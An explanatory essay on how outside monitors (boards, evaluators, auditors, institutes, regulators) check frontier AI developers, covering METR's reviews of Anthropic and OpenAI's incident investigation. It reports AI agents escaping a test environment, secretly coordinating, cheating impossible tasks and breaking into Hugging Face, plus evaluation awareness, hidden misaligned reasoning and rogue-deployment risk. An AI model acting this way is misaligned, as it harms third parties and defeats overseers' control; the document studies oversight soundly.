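# How Outside Monitors Check AI Developers, and How Those Checks Fail

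## What outside monitors do and the two ways they fail

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly test their own products, write their own safety rules and decide whether they have followed them. People outside management are responsible for overseeing these companies: board directors, researchers at non-profit evaluators, hired auditors, scientists at government testing institutes and officials at regulators. Each of these overseers is a monitor, and the company it oversees is the developer. Most of the argument concerns developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known of these developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

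### Why the public needs outsiders

Someone deciding whether to trust a frontier model can try the public version and read what the developer has published, but these leave out a great deal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets a reader work out whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the riskiest systems may never reach the public, because a developer can keep a model for internal use or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails.

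The developer's own staff can see all of this, but the developer gains from a favourable verdict because it wants to sell the model and release it before its competitors release theirs. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose crashes they blame partly on letting the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

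Much of the evidence is confidential for good reasons, so publishing everything would not solve this. Training methods are trade secrets and customer data are private. A full account of a model's weapons-related abilities, or of how its safeguards work, would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Most readers also could not interpret the material. So someone has to examine the confidential evidence and report their conclusions, much as a financial auditor examines a company's books for shareholders who don't read them.

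### What passes between the public, the monitor and the developer

In the simple version of this arrangement, the developer gives the monitor access to models, data, documents, systems and staff, and the monitor gives the public a verdict. The public gives the monitor authority through law, money or enough attention that a bad verdict hurts the developer. If the verdict is good, the developer gains the public's trust, and with it customers and investors.

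In practice, the developer often supplies things that ought to come from the public, such as the monitor's invitation and fee. It may also have the right to redact the monitor's report before publication. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

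Those terms seem to be part of a pattern. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing the risk to trade secrets. That risk is real, but a developer with a broad right to redact can also remove anything that embarrasses it, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

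The confidentiality that makes a monitor necessary also hides the monitor's own mistakes, so the public has to trust the monitor nearly as blindly as it would otherwise have trusted the developer. Better contracts would only partly fix this. Many people with the right skills for monitoring have worked in the AI industry, and Olson (September 2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

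### Five kinds of monitor

Frontier developers in December 2026 face five main kinds of monitor. The usual arrangements follow, though some companies and countries depart from them.

| Monitor | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it may see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Shareholders, or a non-profit or trust with the right to choose directors | The developer | In principle any company record; in practice mostly what managers bring to it | A great deal on paper: it can overrule management and dismiss the chief executive |
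| Non-profit evaluator | Nobody; it sets itself up, and the developer decides whether to let it in | Mainly donors, sometimes the developer | What the developer agrees to show | Nothing; it can publish, within the agreed terms |
| Paid auditor | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | The developer | What the contract covers | Nothing beyond the contract; it can refuse to give a clean opinion |
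| Government institute | A government | Taxpayers | Mostly what developers share by agreement | Little or nothing on its own authority |
| Regulator | A government, under a statute | Taxpayers, sometimes fees from industry | The reports and records that its statute covers | Whatever its statute allows, usually backed by fines |

Evaluators, auditors and institutes have the most technical skill of the outside monitors, but they mostly see what the developer chooses to show them. A regulator can demand information, but only what its statute covers, and that can be narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach triggered no mandatory report, because California's law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines tightly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

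Pressure for stronger outside checks grew during 2026. In September, more than 100 AI experts signed a public letter asking for more independent oversight (Vennavally-Rao, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, 2026). By then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would welcome embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Goyal and colleagues see a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators, who would see a lot, and a large body of ordinary third-party auditors, who would see less but be more independent of the company.

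### Evaluation, verification and auditing

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences matter when a developer announces that outsiders have "checked" a model. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Testing whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack is an evaluation. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a developer's claim that it ran a reported test on the model it released. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, outsiders verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, by that definition, did not yet exist.

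Brundage and colleagues want the audit to cover the whole company because a finding can be correct about one model and still mislead. A developer may guard its flagship product well while its engineers use an internal version with broader permissions. It may also switch on a new tool or loosen a filter the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues call taking a part for the whole an abstraction error.

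### How far in a monitor can see

The shallowest form of access is querying, in which the monitor sends the model questions and reads its answers, ideally before release and with the safety filters off. A monitor may also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which helps to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or underperforming. Researchers class both as black-box access. Grey-box access lets the monitor see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the monitor see all of them, including the activations (the numbers passed between the model's layers), and retrain the model to see what it might do under other conditions.

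A monitor with white-box access to a model may still not know who approved its release, or over whose objections. To find out, it needs internal risk assessments, incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time to the list of what monitors need. Two outside testers, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time a tester can run standard tests but can hardly design new ones or recheck a strange result.

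Developers can object that giving monitors more access could leak valuable secrets. Even grey-box access carries this risk, since researchers have used next-word probabilities to reconstruct hidden details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think developers can manage most of it with precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements.

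How much deeper access improves an audit depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. For catching a developer that passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another, access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, initial access to the hidden layers helped most, and deeper access added little. These are simulations, mostly on small models, but they suggest that a monitor should decide what it wants to find out before negotiating access.

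### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. They considered AAL-1 the best existing practice when they wrote. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of the model, read a limited set of internal documents and take most of the company's statements at face value. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not deliberate concealment. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.

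At AAL-2, auditors spend months, get grey-box access, interview staff across the company and rerun a sample of its internal tests. They should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a secret training run. An audit at this level costs perhaps $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. Auditors stay for years with white-box access, may examine any area of concern, and track the developer's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the developer must pay them. At AAL-4, auditors assume the developer is actively trying to cheat, and add tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections. This level borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day be used to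 verify an agreement between the United States and China. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

### Losing independence

Better access does not help if the monitor will not report what it finds. Independence is a monitor's ability to choose its questions, reach an unwelcome finding and publish it without losing money, access or its role. A monitor can lose its independence to the organisation it watches or to a government that controls its budget and appointments.

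The classic account of the first kind of loss comes from economics. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can do what no company can, such as forbid new competitors or fix prices. This power is worth a fortune to a handful of firms, so they spend heavily to influence how officials use it, while each voter loses too little to make the issue worth studying. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. Since its creation in 1938, it had protected the established airlines by not allowing any new trunk line, a carrier on the main long-distance routes, to start up.

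This is now called regulatory capture, in which a monitor comes to serve those it watches instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article, and they think some of his language exaggerated the power of business. His statistical evidence was also weak. He found that states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways were using weight limits to hold back trucks where the two competed on short routes. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, which would make heavy trucks less dangerous there. The United States also deregulated its airlines within about a decade of the article, which is hard to explain if incumbents control regulation, so capture is better understood as a constant risk than as inevitable.

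The theory needs some adjusting to fit AI, because a non-profit evaluator has no coercive power for a developer to acquire. The developer wants to benefit from the evaluator's good reputation instead. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Evaluators can lose their independence without being bribed, because the people writing this year's report want to be invited back next year.

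### Counting only one risk

A fully independent monitor can also do harm. In his 1993 book on the regulation of health risks, Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, described a problem he called "tunnel vision", in which an agency pursues its mission so single-mindedly that it tries to remove the last tenth of a risk, however little good that does and whatever it costs. *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, a review by Williams that shares the book's title, retells the best-known case. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to make a company spend a further $9.3 million cleaning up a waste site. The site was already going to be clean enough for children to eat its dirt safely on 70 days a year, but the agency wanted 245, even though there were no children in the area and no prospect of houses.

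Breyer's example of sewage sludge weighs lives against lives, so it holds even if money should not count against health. The same agency proposed rules that it expected to save one life every five years. The rules would also have led to more burning of waste, which would have taken two statistical lives every year, and the agency had left those deaths out of its calculations.

A single-risk monitor is judged on, or cares about, only one kind of harm. With AI, it will often overlook the benefits that would have come from something it refused, restricted or delayed. Incentives push monitors this way even when everyone involved is sensible. Zubler (1994), in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, another review of Breyer's book, quotes the former White House official Christopher DeMuth, who thought that regulators fear "above all a conspicuous disaster within their jurisdiction". People can see a disaster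 that a regulator allowed, but they seldom notice a patient who went without a treatment because the regulator delayed it.

Persad (2017), in *Beyond Administrative Tunnel Vision*, traces tunnel vision partly to the statutes that give each agency one purpose, and finds the same pattern in charities that each take on a single problem. He considers the defence that a safety body should look after safety, just as a public defender should fight for her client and leave the wider consequences to others. Persad replies that public administrators have no such client and owe their duty to the public good. The defence works better for a monitor that only measures. An evaluator who reports that a model can help with cyberattacks does nothing wrong by leaving out the model's uses in medicine. The omission becomes a problem when the decision to release the model rests on that finding alone.

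The same monitor can suffer from both capture and tunnel vision, though scholars have sometimes treated them as rival diagnoses. Breyer's 1983 article *Afterword* recalled that by the 1970s some critics saw agencies as captured while others saw them as fanatical about a single mission. Carrigan and Coglianese mention the grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement and so raises the relative costs of new entrants. An agency that adds such a clause to a needlessly strict safety rule is overcautious towards newcomers and obliging towards incumbents. An AI regulator could fail in both ways without any exemption. If it required every developer to pay for a million-dollar audit, the biggest companies could easily afford it, but some of their would-be competitors could not.

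## METR at Anthropic: from invited reviewer to team inside the company

Model Evaluation and Threat Research, or METR (pronounced "meter"), is a non-profit evaluator. It says it studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published a series of checks on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It first commented on a report Anthropic had written about itself, and a year later six METR staff were working inside the company. Readers did not always see more when METR got more access. In November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

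### Grading Anthropic's own arguments

METR's first reviews were of risk reports, which are developers' own written arguments about how dangerous their models are and why their safeguards suffice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the company's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. They asked whether models such as Claude Opus 4 might act on their own, against people's intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk very low but not fully negligible.

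According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR a good deal of material for checking this, including the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of data from earlier tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up on some answers in writing and in calls with staff, asking, for instance, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring software and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

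METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might do some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, working towards goals its developers did not intend without writing the reasoning out where a tester could read it. One draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had by then fixed many of the problems in the report.

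Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's report. METR, which had read both versions, said that the cuts were small, were all marked in the published text, and mostly covered training methods competitors could use. It pressed for a summary of one redacted passage, about how much more capable the newer models were than earlier ones, and Anthropic added some detail. This partly solves the problem that readers cannot tell what a redaction hides, since an outsider who had seen the hidden text could describe the kind of information it contained. But nearly all the evidence still came from Anthropic, so a review like this is much better at catching weak reasoning than false statements.

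The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a version with five passages that the public one lacked. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was less comfortable with the argument. METR worried about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is in a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

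METR was harsher in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development (R&D), in AI or any other field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

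METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic also left much of the evidence it relied on unpublished. It had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions this time, and METR did not consider whether the company was right to leave the unpublished evidence out.

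### The Frontier Risk Report and its terms

The same month, METR published a different kind of assessment, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR chose the question itself and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

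METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. Some of the evidence came from a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring and security systems. According to METR's *Updates*, the exercise turned up several new vulnerabilities.

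On paper, these terms were better than METR's earlier ones. Unlike some previous agreements, this one did not require METR to submit its reports to companies for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to block the report.

METR then listed the ways in which the arrangement fell short, and said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability:

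- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved non-public information for the report.
- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting detail disappeared without a note.
- METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.
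- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR said that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. METR still stood by its conclusions.

These admissions vary in seriousness. Dropping a weak claim that doesn't matter much is ordinary editing. The silent exit is worse, because if a company had seen an alarming result coming and withdrawn, the public would probably never have heard about it, and the remaining companies would have looked like the whole field. The reluctance to compare companies also weakens METR, which has no legal power. Showing that a rival does better is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a developer. A commenter on METR's summary thought that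 the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary scheme, even if everyone at METR acts in good faith.

### Moving in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under the proposal, every frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared this to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and said Anthropic would give evaluators this access whether or not other developers did.

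Anthropic announced that METR's work inside the company had started on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the usual reason for using outside evaluators, which is that the company cannot publish all the evidence about safety, and says that evaluators will share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

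Working inside Anthropic lets the team look around for itself. In the earlier reviews, METR saw what Anthropic sent and whatever else METR thought to ask for. Someone with a login may come across a document that nobody would have thought to send. The drawback, which Goyal and colleagues identified in embedded evaluation, is that the evaluators who see the most are also closest to the company. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The team meets the operational part of that standard only loosely, because it works on Anthropic's hardware and in Anthropic's offices.

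METR's next review came out five days after the announcement but followed the old terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say no conclusion changed while the company was looking at the text. Knowing about a veto can still influence authors, but there isn't much sign of that here.

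The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought low was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to pose a greater risk. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples in the internal version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

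METR reviewed only part of the company's risks. Its two published reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research, but The Next Web thought the report's most serious disclosure concerned chemical and biological weapons. Filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for a large set of contractors' conversations for eleven months. The limited scope of METR's reviews is not a failing on its part, and Anthropic says it also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. But anyone who takes METR's agreement that misalignment risk was low to mean that Anthropic's overall risk was low is making what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

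### The November assessment and what Anthropic removed

METR's deepest look at Anthropic examined whether AI was already speeding up AI research, a possibility the February report had overlooked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models was restricted.

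METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the terms for redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and in return METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR says it shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI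 developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

The evidence that is still public is mostly a calculation from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the calculation includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

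So a reader with only the public evidence could believe that progress had barely accelerated or that it had nearly tripled. METR prefers a figure of about two partly because of material that the reader cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly reads the public figures as only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That redaction may matter most, because a temporary doubling is much less worrying than one with nothing to stop it growing.

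METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. There is some reason to think the evidence changed minds inside METR. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, who is on METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A group that set out to confirm a dramatic acceleration would presumably have started with a higher number.

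One of METR's own researchers had objected to this sort of trust a few weeks earlier, speaking only for herself. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditing in the usual sense. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could mark true or false. If so, progress depends on many people arguing over the same evidence, which they can't do if only one evaluator has seen it.

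In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the company.

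Anthropic's worry about leaks is reasonable. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but every outside body that holds a developer's secrets is one more place to steal them from. That risk is a good reason not to email the full report to a parliament, but a weaker reason not to let a few legislators or scientists read it under supervision at Anthropic's offices, which is the sort of precaution that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

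### Just under two

On the same day, METR published a shorter companion piece about what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's public risk report had acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

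The exact size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI could plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought that the August report had understated the acceleration and that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, read the public one as showing that Anthropic was now past the threshold.

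On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it had met the threshold. The record doesn't establish that METR forced the admission. In an earlier version of the filing, which Cotra quotes and which came out before METR's assessment, Anthropic had already said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended version, Anthropic based its statement on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have influenced the wording, or both organisations may have been watching the same numbers rise.

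### The six engagements side by side

| Engagement | What METR saw | Company control over publication | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, answers from staff | Anthropic redacted its own report and METR commented on the cuts; METR could not publish the checklist answers | METR agreed that the risk was low |
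| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Anthropic withheld five passages of its own report from the public | METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, May 2026 | The risk report and additional non-public material | Anthropic left much of its evidence unpublished; METR did not assess that choice | METR found the evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion on other grounds |
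| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | The most capable internal models of four companies, raw chains of thought, non-public information | No veto; each company could redact its own information or leave silently | METR found small rogue deployments plausible, but not highly robust ones |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto and redact, and did neither | Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
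| Research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the most informative evidence | METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with AI probably the main cause |

METR became more critical of Anthropic's reasoning over the year, but whenever Anthropic rated a catastrophic risk as low, METR agreed. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low. METR's reasons for agreeing were often that the models could not yet do much damage, or that the public had used one for weeks without disaster. These reasons will get weaker as the models improve. METR has shown that it will publish a finding that embarrasses Anthropic, but it has not yet had to tell the company that a model was too dangerous to use, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

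### Money, staff and friends

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR would fail that test. In an article published in September, after Amodei's pledge and before the October terms, Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, depends on it financially and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

The financial charge is the most complicated. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from technical work for the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

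METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. This is true, but METR has $71 million in commitments and could probably buy its own tokens for public models. Losing access to unreleased models, which it could not buy at any price, would hurt it far more. Anthropic would have the same leverage over a monitor that paid for all its tokens.

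Gyges also traces an indirect link between Anthropic and METR through donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges says METR has mostly cut this tie, but recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR names neither organisation among the donors on its website, but says it has many others that it doesn't list.

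The personal connections are easier to establish. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Bowman and colleagues list him among the four people who wrote the pilot sabotage report. In its first review, METR was therefore assessing work by someone who had run the main funder of its parent organisation. METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI developers. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

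METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges guesses that only a tiny fraction of the 35 work directly on evaluating models. This may be too pessimistic, since METR lists 25 people as technical staff, but those people also do research and work with other developers, including OpenAI. The November assessment took two and a half people's time and covered one question. Six people inside Anthropic can investigate a few things well but can't monitor everything the company does, and Amodei's list of duties for embedded evaluators is long.

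Gyges objects most to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank cannot ask the supervisor to leave. METR's staff know that Anthropic can withdraw their access if they make themselves unwelcome. This criticism is sound, but the article does not support Gyges's accusation that Amodei made the comparison to sabotage real regulation. The October terms improve METR's right to publish, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could presumably end them.

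METR's best reply to the remaining criticisms is its conflict-of-interest policy. METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, that it reduces conflicts where it can, and that it discloses in its assessments any that remain. It seems to follow this policy, since much of the case against it comes from its own disclosures, including the social ties and the admissions in the Frontier Risk Report. Gyges also praises its candour.

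Disclosure works best when readers can both discount the author's opinion and check the evidence. After the November redactions, readers could no longer check the evidence, so METR's ties to Anthropic matter more. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could easily afford this, and Anthropic would not have to reveal any secrets.

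## OpenAI's four assessors and the standard for independent evaluation

About two months after its own AI agents hacked another company, OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a very capable research model that it did not plan to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show everything the models could do, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents got out anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face. OpenAI says that nobody intended this and that the agents were trying to solve their test problems.

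METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test would be scored. The agents were trying to fool a check that METR thinks did not exist.

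OpenAI was slow to realise what had happened. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found agents in an earlier run using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

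### What the investigators could look into

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help with its internal investigation and invited METR to study how the agents had behaved. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

The seven questions they agreed with OpenAI were almost all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement ruled out questions about how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR therefore could not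 judge the company's conduct. The only source on why staff let the June run continue was OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check.

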